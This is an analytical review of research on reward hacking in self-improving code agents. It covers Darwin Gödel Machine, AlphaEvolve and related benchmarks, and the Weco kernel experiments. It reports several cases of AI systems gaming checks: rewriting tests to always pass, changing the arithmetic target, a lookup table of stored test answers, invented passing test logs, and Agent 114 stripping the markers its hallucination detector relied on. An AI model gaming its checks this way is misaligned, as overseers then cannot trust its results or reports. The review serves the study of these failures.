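Researchers often measure reward hacking by letting the agent see some tests and hiding others. If a solution passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, they count it as a hack. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Countdown-Code* why this conclusion is hasty.

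They began with a task where the truth is easy to check. A model has to combine some numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, and it may edit both the solution file and the test file, a deliberate loophole. The *proxy reward* is 1 if the test file reports success. The *true reward*, which the model never sees, is 1 if the answer really reaches the original target with the original numbers. A hack is then any attempt with

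proxy reward = 1 and true reward = 0

When one model couldn't make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10 with arithmetic, it changed the target to 175, which it could reach. Another model rewrote the test so that it always passed.

Khalifa and colleagues also show how filtering by test results can spread cheating. They collected worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept only those that passed the tests, as is common practice. About 1.2% of the examples they kept were hacks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct didn't learn to cheat from practising with the proxy reward alone, but when it was trained on these examples first, it cheated on 96% of problems. A self-modifying agent with a frozen model can't learn to cheat this way, but its archive can accumulate cheating versions if the loop keeps any version that scores well.

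Most programming tasks have no exact true reward, so Khalifa and colleagues used ordinary benchmarks to compare solutions that passed the visible tests but didn't solve the general problem. One function was supposed to add up a list of numbers after squaring some of them. It returned 6 for the list 1, 2, 3 and 14 for the list 1, 4, 9, the two lists in the visible tests, and 0 for everything else, which is clearly a hack. Another solution sorted a list and limited how much each number could exceed the one before it, but forgot to set the first number to 1, an ordinary bug that the visible tests missed. Both solutions pass the visible tests, so you have to read the code to see which one is a hack.

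They therefore had a small language model, GPT-5-nano, judge each solution, and compared its verdicts with those of human reviewers. Agreement ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is good but leaves many disputed cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) also found that language-model judges were highly effective in clear-cut cases, and that hidden tests added very little.

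Hidden tests can also miss hacks, since a downloaded official fix passes all of them. Gomez avoids this by judging what the agent did, so any edit to the test files counts as a hack even if the solution is correct. Hacking rates aren't comparable between studies that define hacking differently.

### Public and private scores over 100 steps

The best-known measurements of how hacking grows during a long search come from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, by four researchers at Weco AI. Despite the paper's title, its agents improved other programs and did not edit their own harness, so they are closer to AlphaEvolve than to the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprinted the paper as an appendix to *SpecBench*, a later study with different tasks, so these measurements do not come from the SpecBench benchmark.

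At each step, an agent proposed edits, ran the public evaluation and used the score to choose which version to develop further. The researchers tracked a private score that the agent never saw. They ran three models on two sets of tasks for 100 steps, with three trials each:

- Kernel-Bench has 43 tasks that involve speeding up a kernel, a small routine that runs on a graphics processor. The public score is the kernel's speedup when it runs alone. The private score is the speed of training a complete model with the kernel built in.
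- ALE-Bench tasks call for good approximate solutions to scheduling, packing and similar problems. The researchers used 10 of them. The public score covers a few test instances and the private score covers the full hidden set.

They labeled a result as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private score did not. These were the rates for the basic agent:

| Model | Kernel-Bench | ALE-Bench |
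|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% (±0.8) | 43.3% (±19.3) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% (±4.1) | 55.7% (±5.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% (±3.1) | 33.3% (±13.1) |

On Kernel-Bench, the gap between the share of tasks with a public gain and the share with a private gain grew from 26.4 points at step 10 to 57.8 points at step 100. The agents seem to have found most of the real improvements early and mainly improved the public score in later steps.

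The word "hacking" is too strong for much of this. The private ALE-Bench score covers more instances of the same problems, so a gain that appears only in the public score is mostly overfitting to a small sample. The Kernel-Bench label does catch real exploits, such as a kernel that gains speed by switching off calculations that training needs. But it also catches a legitimate kernel that is faster alone and makes no measurable difference to a full training run. Because the cutoff is exactly 1.0 times the original speed, timing noise alone could get such a kernel labelled as hacking. The rates are better read as the share of apparent improvements that did not appear in the private score or in full training, and they are still alarming.

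The researchers also tried a remedy called retrospection, which left the scoring unchanged. At certain steps, the model reviewed the search history, judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark, and passed any warning on to later prompts.

| When the model reviewed the search | Kernel-Bench hacking rate | ALE-Bench hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
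| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Some of the improvement from reviewing 15% of steps is probably luck, since reviewing 10% or 20% doesn't help and there is no obvious reason for the difference. Reviewing each new best score is a more plausible remedy, but it raised the rate on ALE-Bench by 20 points. Retrospection doesn't look like a dependable fix while the public score still determines which version survives.

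SpecBench, a set of 30 large programming tasks, gives an example of that kind of selection. Its visible tests check features one at a time, and its hidden tests combine them. On the task of writing a C compiler, a search using GPT-5.2-Codex first produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It then produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers, which recognized the visible test programs and returned the right output for each. The search selected the table, which scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones.

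Such blatant exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote parts that worked separately but failed together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as hacking too, though they acknowledge that it isn't deliberate. They also report a hacking gap of 14.5 points for a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 built under human supervision and that nobody had tuned on SpecBench. The compiler's main fault was accepting invalid programs, which its development tests never checked for, so it would be fairer to call the problem incomplete tests than hacking.

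*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found contrary evidence in an agent that does rewrite its own harness. It repeated the kernel experiment on successive versions of the agent, which the loop had selected by a numeric grade on other tasks. The hacking rate fell in later versions, measured on 38 combinations of a kernel and a model to train with it. The sample is small and the researchers couldn't say which rewrites were responsible, but the result suggests that selecting on a score doesn't always make an agent more prone to hacking on tasks outside the selection benchmark.

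## What the Darwin Gödel Machine results show

The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues published their prompts and task lists, so outsiders can check how much of the gain carried over to tasks the loop had never used. On Polyglot, roughly 60% of the gain carried over. The share on SWE-bench can't be determined from the paper, because the loop had used every task on which the researchers scored the final agent.

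### The loop in detail

The starting agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a model from October 2024. It had one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files, so changing one line with it meant rewriting the entire file. The researchers kept the agent simple to make any improvement easy to see. Each run lasted 80 iterations and produced one new agent per iteration.

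To pick a parent, the loop gives every agent in the archive a weight, leaving out any agent with a perfect score:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the agent's score and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A childless agent that scores 50% has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that scores 20%. Once the better agent has nine such children, its weight has fallen to 0.05, and the two agents have about the same chance of being selected.

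The formula is sensitive to luck. On 60 tasks, an agent that really solves 40% will often score 46%, and those 6 points raise its weight by about half. It then gets more children than it would have with a score of 40%.

According to the paper's main text, the parent analyses its own logs to decide what to change, but in the experiments a separate model, OpenAI's o1, did this. It read the parent's code and the record of a failed task, then proposed one improvement in the style of a GitHub issue. The parent made this change to its own code. It could not edit the diagnosis prompt, the parent-selection formula or the rules of the archive.

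On SWE-bench, the loop tested each new agent in up to three stages:

- 10 tasks, to check that the agent could still edit code.
- 50 more tasks, for agents that passed the check.
- 140 more, for agents that solved over 40% of the first 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive.

The Polyglot evaluation was cheaper. An agent that solved more than 40% of 10 screening tasks moved on to a set of 50 tasks. Claude still wrote the edits to the agents' code, but the agents used OpenAI's o3-mini to attempt the tasks.

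One SWE-bench run cost about $22,000. Putting a single agent through 60 tasks cost about $350 on SWE-bench and $5 on Polyglot.

### From 20% to 50%

The best agent solved 50% of the 200 SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, solved 51% of the same tasks with the same model. The changes that improved the agent were mostly ordinary engineering. It could now view part of a file and replace a single passage. It also made several attempts at each task and used another model call to choose the best one.

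Luck can't explain most of this 30-point gain. If all of the run's working agents had been equally good and had attempted all 200 tasks, the highest score would have been about 8 points above their true success rate on average.

The absolute score has dated quickly. According to *ORACLE-SWE* (2026), models such as GPT-5 already solve over 70% of SWE-bench Verified.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with a part removed or changed:

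| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) | New agents that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| The best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not given |
| No archive, the latest agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

The archive seems to matter most. Without it, one bad edit damages every later version, and the score barely moved.

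The full system's 11-point advantage over the version in which the starting agent makes every edit is the main evidence that self-modification itself helps, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper reports repeated runs only for Polyglot, so the SWE-bench comparison probably rests on one run of each version. The full system also cost more than twice as much as the version without self-modification, which cost about $10,000. It had 41 working agents to choose from, compared with 26, so some of its advantage comes from searching more. However, producing more working agents also suggests that the evolved agents wrote better edits.

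The researchers ran the full system three times on Polyglot and got a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Each of the 50 tasks is worth 2 points, so the three scores must have been 38%, 42% and 42%. The headline run scored 38%, the lowest of the three, so the researchers didn't cherry-pick it. But all three runs searched on the same 50 tasks, so their consistent scores could come from overfitting to those tasks.

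### What leaked into the search

The diagnosis prompt for SWE-bench gave o1 the private tests for the failed task and their results. The agent never saw these while working on a task, but the request o1 then wrote shaped the next version of the agent, so details of the private tests could reach the harness indirectly. The prompt did tell o1 to propose general improvements and to avoid hard-coding anything specific to one repository, such as file paths.

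The reported 50.0% on SWE-bench comes from the same 200 tasks the loop used to rank its best agents, so there was no final test on held-out SWE-bench tasks.

Those tasks also came from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Django supplied all 10 tasks in the first stage, 25 of the next 50 and 118 of the last 140, for a total of 153 out of 200. The documentation generator Sphinx supplied the other 25 in the second stage, and the astronomy library Astropy supplied the other 22 in the third. A change to the agent that helps on Django would raise the score about as much as one that helps on every project.

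Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with access to the private tests could hard-code solutions. They report that they inspected the logs and the modifications by hand and found no sign of this, and that the improvements carried over to other tasks and models. They have also released the models' output logs, so others can repeat the inspection.

Manual inspection is good at ruling out stored answers, but much worse at catching changes that look general and happen to suit the benchmark. For example, one change on the way to the best SWE-bench agent rejects any patch that is empty or edits only test files, and makes the agent try again, up to three attempts in all. On SWE-bench this rule can only help, because a patch that leaves the program unchanged always fails. In ordinary work, though, a programmer may well ask only for a new test, and this agent would treat a correct answer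 as a failure.

The code that recognizes test files also generalizes poorly. It matches paths that begin with "tests/" or "test_", or that end in "_test.py". Django and Sphinx keep their tests in a top-level "tests" folder, so the rule works for all 60 tasks in the first two stages. Astropy keeps its tests in folders inside the package, so the rule misclassifies them as source code. The flaw is minor and may have nothing to do with overfitting, but the 60 tasks could not have exposed it, and neither could a search for memorized answers.

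A direct test would have cost about $3,500, around a sixth of the cost of the search. At $350 for 60 tasks, running one agent on the 300 unused tasks in SWE-bench Verified would cost about $1,750, and the test would run both the first and the best agent. The total might be somewhat higher because the best agent is more expensive to run.

### How much of the Polyglot gain carried over

For Polyglot the researchers did run both agents on the full benchmark. Its 225 tasks fit the published percentages, since 14.2% is 32 tasks and 30.7% is 69. If each agent solved as many of the 50 search tasks in this run as it had during the search, subtraction gives its score on the other 175:

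| Agent (o3-mini) | 50 search tasks | Other 175 tasks | All 225 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 7 (14.0%) | 25 (14.3%) | 32 (14.2%) |
| Evolved agent | 19 (38.0%) | 50 (28.6%) | 69 (30.7%) |
| Gain | 24.0 points | 14.3 points | 16.4 points |

About 60% of the gain carried over, and the optimism gap was about 10 points. The gain on the other 175 tasks was more than three standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

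The 60% is probably a slight underestimate. The loop picked the evolved agent partly for its luck on the 50 tasks, so the agent would tend to solve fewer than 19 of them the second time. If it solved 16, it must have solved 53 of the others, and two thirds of the gain carried over. A smaller error in the other direction comes from the 10 screening tasks, which the loop also used. One of them is among the 50, so nine of the other 175 tasks were not entirely new to the loop.

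The size of the gap is also uncertain. A score on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, so a difference this large in one run could be partly due to chance. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a second measurement. Its system extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting the agent rewrite the procedure that decides what to change, a job that o1 did under a fixed prompt in the original. Over five runs on Polyglot with the original settings, the median score rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 tasks and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark.

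By the same subtraction, the score on the other 175 tasks rose from 6.9% to 24.6%, almost 90% of the gain on the 50. This figure is rough because the two medians may come from different runs, but it suggests that most of the Polyglot gain is real and that the original run may have overfitted more than is typical.

### The transfer tests

Zhang and colleagues' other reply is that the improvements transfer. They took the best agent from each benchmark and tried it with other models or on the other benchmark, always against the starting agent:

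| Evolved on | Tested on | Model in the test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | The same 200 SWE-bench tasks | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | The same 200 SWE-bench tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot, 225 tasks | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench, 200 tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, 225 tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
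| Polyglot | Polyglot, 225 tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

(The paper doesn't name the model for the two tests that switch benchmark, but the starting scores match only one model in each case.)

The most impressive result, 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is weak evidence about overfitting to tasks, because the loop had used the same 200 tasks. It does show that the agent's changes didn't only suit the quirks of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The starting agent scored 19.0% with the newer model, no better than with the old one, so its clumsy harness was probably holding both models back. A self-modifying agent can improve much more when it starts with a bad harness than with a good one.

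The best evidence for general skill is that the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot. This was double the starting score and within four tasks of the agent evolved on Polyglot, even though no Polyglot task had guided its development, most of the programming languages were new to it, and it ran on a different model. Better tools for viewing and editing files can explain this result, but leaked SWE-bench tests can't.

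The Polyglot agent transferred badly. It scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, solving nine more of the 200 tasks than the initial agent, which is not much more than one standard error if the two agents' errors are independent. With the two Claude models, its advantage on Polyglot shrank from 37 tasks to about three. Zhang and colleagues conclude from these results too that the improvements generalize across models, but losing more than 90% of the gain is evidence against that.

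The Polyglot agent's changes most likely made up for weaknesses of o3-mini. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 32.0%, slightly more than the agent scored with o3-mini after 80 rounds of self-modification. Testing on new tasks with the same model can't reveal this kind of fit, which is a good reason to test with other models too.

Zhang and colleagues also tested transfer across programming languages. They ran the loop on Polyglot's Python tasks only, and the resulting agent did about as well on the other languages as the agent evolved on all of them. Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, takes the transfer results together as proof in its announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that the improvements were "not merely adaptations overfit to its model or task". That conclusion is fair for the SWE-bench agent but too strong for the Polyglot one.

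### A perfect score from missing markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine also produced a clear case of reward hacking in a side experiment with a different goal. When its context grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one case, it invented a log of six Django tests that all passed. The log stayed in the agent's context, so the agent went on as if its code worked.

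Sakana AI describes these invented logs as the system hacking its reward function. At least for the main experiments, they are better described as a fault that made the agent worse, because a made-up log has no effect on SWE-bench's hidden tests.

The researchers then used the loop to try to fix the fault. They tested each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. An agent scored up to 1 point per task for not inventing any tool use, and up to 2 if it also used a tool in every call to the model. The detector relied on special markers that the harness wrote into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's plain text, the model was imitating a tool call.

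In a run of 150 iterations, Agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2 with real improvements, such as deleting invented tool results from the model's output. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had removed the markers used to detect invented tool calls, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the model could still invent tool calls without being detected.

The edit replaces the markers with a tidier record of each tool call, under a comment that describes a "structured format instead of text markers". A reviewer skimming the change could easily take it for routine tidying. We can't tell from the published code whether the agent was trying to defeat the detector, but any loop that ranked agents by score would have put agent 114 first regardless of its intent.

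The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agent. They report that this kind of hacking was more common when the code was visible, so hiding it helped, but the agent could still edit the log that the detector read. Sakana AI says that the archive's record of every change made the problem easy to spot. But in this case a person knew what to look for, and the score was suspiciously perfect.

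### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, built a successor that chooses parents differently. It judges an agent by its whole family, meaning the agent and all its descendants:

family score = successes in the family ÷ attempts in the family

A mediocre agent whose children do well can outrank a high-scoring agent whose children do poorly. The system also tests agents one task at a time, so it can drop a poor agent early instead of running a fixed set of tests on it.

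One comparison used the first 60 SWE-bench tasks, with GPT-5 writing the edits and GPT-5 mini attempting the tasks. Every method started at 40.0%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks, which is too small to show that either finds better agents. However, the Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half the computing time. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 13 points here, compared with 30 in the original run. The two experiments differ in tasks and budget, but the smaller gain would make sense if stronger models depend less on the harness.

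The paper's larger claim is that its agent matches the best agents designed by people. The loop searched on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and raised GPT-5 mini's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The researchers then tested the winner on SWE-bench Lite, another selection of 300 tasks from the original SWE-bench. This is not a separate benchmark, because 93 of the 300 tasks are also in Verified. To their credit, the researchers also report the result without the overlap:

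| Agent and model | 207 tasks not in Verified | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, GPT-5 mini | 34.8% | 44.0% |
| Evolved agent, GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 49.0% |
| SWE-agent (designed by people), GPT-5 mini | 39.6% | 47.6% |
| Evolved agent, GPT-5 | 48.8% | 57.3% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.3% | 56.7% |

On the 207 unseen tasks, the gain over the starting agent was 5.3 points, or 11 tasks. That is about two thirds of the 8.2-point gain on the tasks used for the search, close to the share of the gain that carried over in the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot run. With only 207 tasks, 5.3 points is between one and two standard errors, so the size of the real gain is quite uncertain.

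On the unseen tasks, the evolved agent solves only one more task than SWE-agent, both when the two agents use GPT-5 mini and when one uses GPT-5 and the other Claude 4 Sonnet. The paper uses both "matches" and "surpasses" to describe this result, but a one-task lead supports only "matches". The second comparison also can't show which harness is better, because the agents use different models.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues also tested the agent on SWE-bench-Live, whose tasks are more recent and so less likely to be contaminated. With GPT-5.1 Codex mini, it solved 27.0% of them, ahead of the leaderboard's previous best of 24.7%. They don't give the starting agent's score with the same model, so either the self-modification or the newer model could have produced the lead.

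### Did it get better at improving itself?

All these results measure how well an agent solves programming tasks. The more ambitious claim is that a better coding agent is also better at improving itself, which would let the gains compound.

The experiment in which the starting agent made every edit offers some support for the claim that the Darwin Gödel Machine got better at improving itself, since the fixed editor produced fewer working agents and a lower final score than the full system. But any such improvement was limited to implementing changes, because o1 decided which changes to request, using a prompt that never changed.

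Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested the assumption more directly by comparing, for each agent in the archive, the score that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses to choose parents with the best result among the agent's descendants. The correlation was 0.285 on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot, where 1 is perfect. The family score correlated much more strongly, at 0.778 and 0.626. The best result among descendants depends partly on luck and on how many descendants an agent has, which would weaken any correlation. Even so, a high benchmark score seems to predict poorly which agents will produce good successors.

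*Hyperagents* reports a more pessimistic result for the original Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers adapted it to two new jobs, predicting whether conferences accept research papers and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then took the agents that had seemed best at producing improved versions and used them to improve an agent for a third job, grading answers to mathematical Olympiad problems. After 50 rounds, the median score was still 0.0. Agents from the paper's new system, which can rewrite their own improvement procedure, reached 0.630 on the same test.

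This test puts the original system at a disadvantage. The initial agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so much of the new system's gain may come from fixing that. The transferred agents also came from the adapted runs, not the SWE-bench run, and the Darwin Gödel Machine wasn't designed to improve graders of mathematics. The result fits a modest reading of the original paper, in which getting better at coding helps with editing a coding agent but isn't a general skill at improving agents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, write that even their own results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

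### Real use

As far as the published record shows, nobody has used the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents for real software work. Zhang and colleagues say in their ethics statement that they did not deploy the agents in real development environments, and they call benchmark gains "necessary but insufficient" indicators of general progress.

The loop also didn't take into account what each agent cost to run. The better agents were generally more expensive, partly because they made several attempts at each task, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. A team choosing between the starting agent and the evolved one would have to weigh the extra successes against the extra cost, which the published scores don't include.

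The better file tools are the most plausible practical benefit, because programmers need to view and edit parts of files in any project. The rule that rejects patches containing only tests raises the score on SWE-bench but would get in the way when a user asks the agent to write tests, which is a common request. A user would have to find such rules by reading the agent's code or by giving it work that the benchmark doesn't contain.

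## What the AlphaEvolve results show

The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores estimated how well an agent would do on tasks it hadn't seen. Many of AlphaEvolve's scores measure the result itself. If the goal is a mathematical object with a certain property, and a program can check that property completely, an object that passes is a valid result no matter how many attempts came before it. Google's published results also include some scored with simulators or samples of inputs, and a search can overfit to those as it can to any benchmark.

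### The search loop

Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve to improve programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user supplies a starting program, which can be crude, and marks the blocks of code that the system may change. The user also writes the evaluation function, a program that runs each candidate and returns one or more scores. The loop then repeats five steps:

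1. A database of earlier programs supplies a parent and a few others as inspiration.
2. A prompt sampler combines these programs, their scores and any background from the user into a prompt.
3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage to find in the parent and a passage to put in its place.
4. The system applies the edits and runs the evaluation function on the new program.
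5. Promising programs go into the database with their scores.

For the 2025 results, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced a large number of suggestions, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro added occasional better ones. One evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing, so users can set up an evaluation cascade, in which a candidate must do well on each test before moving on to a harder one. The database keeps a variety of programs so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

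AlphaEvolve never edits the code that runs this loop, the rule for choosing parents or the evaluation function. One partial exception is that a language model can suggest new instructions for the prompts, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate database. A better score on a task doesn't make AlphaEvolve better at improving programs, although Zhang and colleagues hoped it would do so for their coding agent. The closest AlphaEvolve comes to such a feedback loop is indirect, through speeding up the training of Gemini models that later versions of AlphaEvolve can use. Novikov and colleagues call these gains moderate and say the loop takes months.

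### When the score is the goal

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of single numbers. The method taught in school takes 64, and one based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work takes 49.

Such a scheme is a list of 48 products. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix, A, by a weighted sum of entries from the second, B. Each entry of the answer, C, is a weighted sum of the 48 products. The scheme is correct if, for every choice of an entry a of A, an entry b of B and an entry c of C,

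u₁(a)v₁(b)w₁(c) + … + u₄₈(a)v₄₈(b)w₄₈(c) = 1 if a × b belongs in the formula for c, and 0 otherwise

where u, v and w are the weights. Each matrix has 16 entries, so there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, and a computer can check all of them. A scheme that satisfies them multiplies every pair of 4×4 matrices correctly, so there is no unseen pair on which it could fail. The winner's curse doesn't apply either, because a wrong scheme fails the check no matter how many others the search has tried.

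The check is this reliable only if the arithmetic is exact. The 48 products came from a program that AlphaEvolve evolved, which searches for the weights by gradient descent, adjusting them a little at a time to reduce the error. This tends to produce weights like 0.4999998 and a scheme that is only nearly right. Approximate schemes can need fewer multiplications than exact ones, so an evaluator that tolerated small errors could have rewarded an inexact scheme. The evaluator therefore rounds every weight to the nearest integer or half-integer, which a computer can add and multiply without error. The prompt also asks for programs that produce weights close to these values.

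The score that guided the search combined the fewest multiplications found for each matrix size with the share of random starting points that reached that number. The evolved program may well be tuned to the sizes it was scored on, and it might do badly on others. That would matter to someone who wanted a general method for finding schemes, but it doesn't affect whether the 48-multiplication scheme is correct.

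For 14 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve found algorithms that use one to three fewer multiplications than the best previously known. For a 3×4 matrix times a 4×7 matrix, for example, it reduced the number from 66 to 63. It only matched the record for two 3×3 matrices (23) and two 5×5 matrices (93). For some sizes, the researchers improved the results by putting their own ideas into the starting program.

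An exact check proves that a matrix multiplication scheme is valid, but not that it is new or useful. The claim to have improved on Strassen after 56 years holds only for schemes that also work recursively on larger matrices and aren't limited to special number systems. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that a 47-multiplication scheme already existed for arithmetic with only 0 and 1. Fewer multiplications don't guarantee a faster program, because running time also depends on additions and memory access.

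### Over 50 mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems where the goal is to find the best possible construction, such as the densest packing of some shape. It matched the best known construction for about 75% of them and found a better one for about 20%. Many of the matched constructions are probably optimal.

AlphaEvolve raised a record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593 for the number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The computer stores the spheres' positions only approximately, so checking an arrangement takes an extra step. A follow-up study, *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), describes accepting an arrangement once the total overlap is below about 10⁻²⁰. A mathematical argument then shows that an exact arrangement exists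 nearby.

Each new construction is an exact result, but the 20% is a score on a sample of problems that wasn't random. Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries and advised on how to formulate them, so the 20% is a poor guide to how AlphaEvolve would do on a randomly chosen open problem. Georgiev and colleagues give a fuller picture by reporting failures as well as successes on 67 problems, including some they tried only briefly. They conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics, and probably the wrong tool when a problem needs a deep new idea.

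Contamination also affects these results less than it affects a coding benchmark, because a remembered construction is still correct, though it is no evidence that the system can discover new ones. On several classical inequalities with known answers, AlphaEvolve guessed the right function within a couple of attempts, apparently because the language model recognized the problem. The model didn't seem to recognize the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, and AlphaEvolve reached 1.508 when the true constant is about 1.5675. That problem is also harder, so recognition may not explain the whole difference.

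### Four results from Google's own systems

The four engineering results that Novikov and colleagues report for AlphaEvolve are closer to ordinary benchmark scores, because the goal is good performance on future work and the search tests candidates on only a sample of such work.

| Task | What guided the search | Later check | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Simulator using past workloads | Unseen recent workloads, then the whole fleet | 0.7% of computing resources recovered |
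| Splitting up matrix multiplications for Gemini training | Running time on real chips, for half of the collected input shapes | The other half of the shapes, then production | 23% faster kernel, 1% less training time |
| Simplifying an arithmetic circuit in a chip | Area and power use | Formal checks and review by the chip's designers | No figure |
| Speeding up attention, a core operation in language models | Running time for one model configuration | Random inputs during the search, then expert review | 32% faster kernel, 15% faster surrounding code |

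The data-centre result has the best evidence. Google's scheduler, Borg, first works out which machines can run a job, then ranks them. AlphaEvolve changed only a function that contributes to the ranking, so a bad function could waste resources but couldn't send a job to a machine unable to run it. The function it found is very short:

priority = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the job's CPU requirement divided by the machine's free CPU, and m is the same ratio for memory. The last two terms lower the priority least when c and m are equal. A job that would take 20% of both gets a priority of −2.4. If it would take 10% of the CPU and 80% of the memory, the priority is about −9, because the machine would be left with plenty of CPU but too little memory for other jobs to use it. A formula this short can encode very little that is specific to the past workloads. It also beat the existing function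 on unseen data, and measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator.

Outsiders can't verify the 0.7% figure because Google hasn't published the workloads or the simulator, and the paper doesn't explain how the engineers estimated what the old function would have achieved over the same period. The paper also doesn't report a margin of error or how many candidates the engineers tried on the unseen workloads. If they tried many, the unseen data would have become part of the selection, though the measurements across the fleet make this less worrying.

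For the Gemini kernel, AlphaEvolve improved the rule that divides a large matrix multiplication into smaller tiles, which affects the speed but not the answer. Splitting the set of input shapes into two halves was a sensible precaution, but the paper reports only one average speedup "across all kernels", so nobody outside Google can calculate the optimism gap between the halves. The 23% kernel speedup and the 1% reduction in total training time are consistent if the kernel takes up roughly a twentieth of training time. The reduction in training time is the more useful figure because, as the Weco experiments showed, a kernel can be faster on its own without speeding up training.

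The circuit result is the weakest. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, and the designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But tools that Google uses later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip might have been the same without AlphaEvolve.

Human experts confirmed that the final attention code is correct for all possible inputs, because tests on random inputs could have missed a rare error. The speedup is for one configuration of one model, and the paper doesn't claim that it carries over to others or that Google has deployed the code.

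### Loopholes in the evaluators

A mathematical score is exact only if the evaluator checks the whole condition. Often it can't, because the condition covers infinitely many points and the evaluator samples only some of them. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited such approximations, and sometimes the unreliable answers of cheap language models used in the scoring.

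In the first problem the researchers tried, they asked AlphaEvolve for a function that would maximize a quantity defined by an integral, without restricting the kind of function. It always ended up with a wildly irregular one that the numerical integration evaluated incorrectly, giving an impossibly high score. The researchers say that if they tried again, they would allow only step functions with a fixed step size, a restriction that worked on similar problems.

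AlphaEvolve found a subtler loophole in a problem about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. The goal was to find how few triangles a graph can contain for a given density of edges. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted each one by its edge density and triangle density, joined the dots with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller area scored better. But the curve of true minimums bulges upward between certain points, so a straight line between two valid graphs can pass below it. AlphaEvolve chose graphs whose connecting lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible. The researchers noticed because the area was smaller than the proven minimum.

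The repaired evaluator replaces the straight lines with an upper bound that holds everywhere. From each dot, it draws a horizontal line to the left and a line with a slope of 3 to the right, and it counts only the area below all of these lines. This area is never smaller than the true area. With the new score, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

Some of the other safeguards were in place to prevent exploits:

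- In a search for seven cylinders that all touch one another, near-parallel cylinders could have exploited numerical errors. The evaluator therefore required every contact to fall inside a fixed cube.
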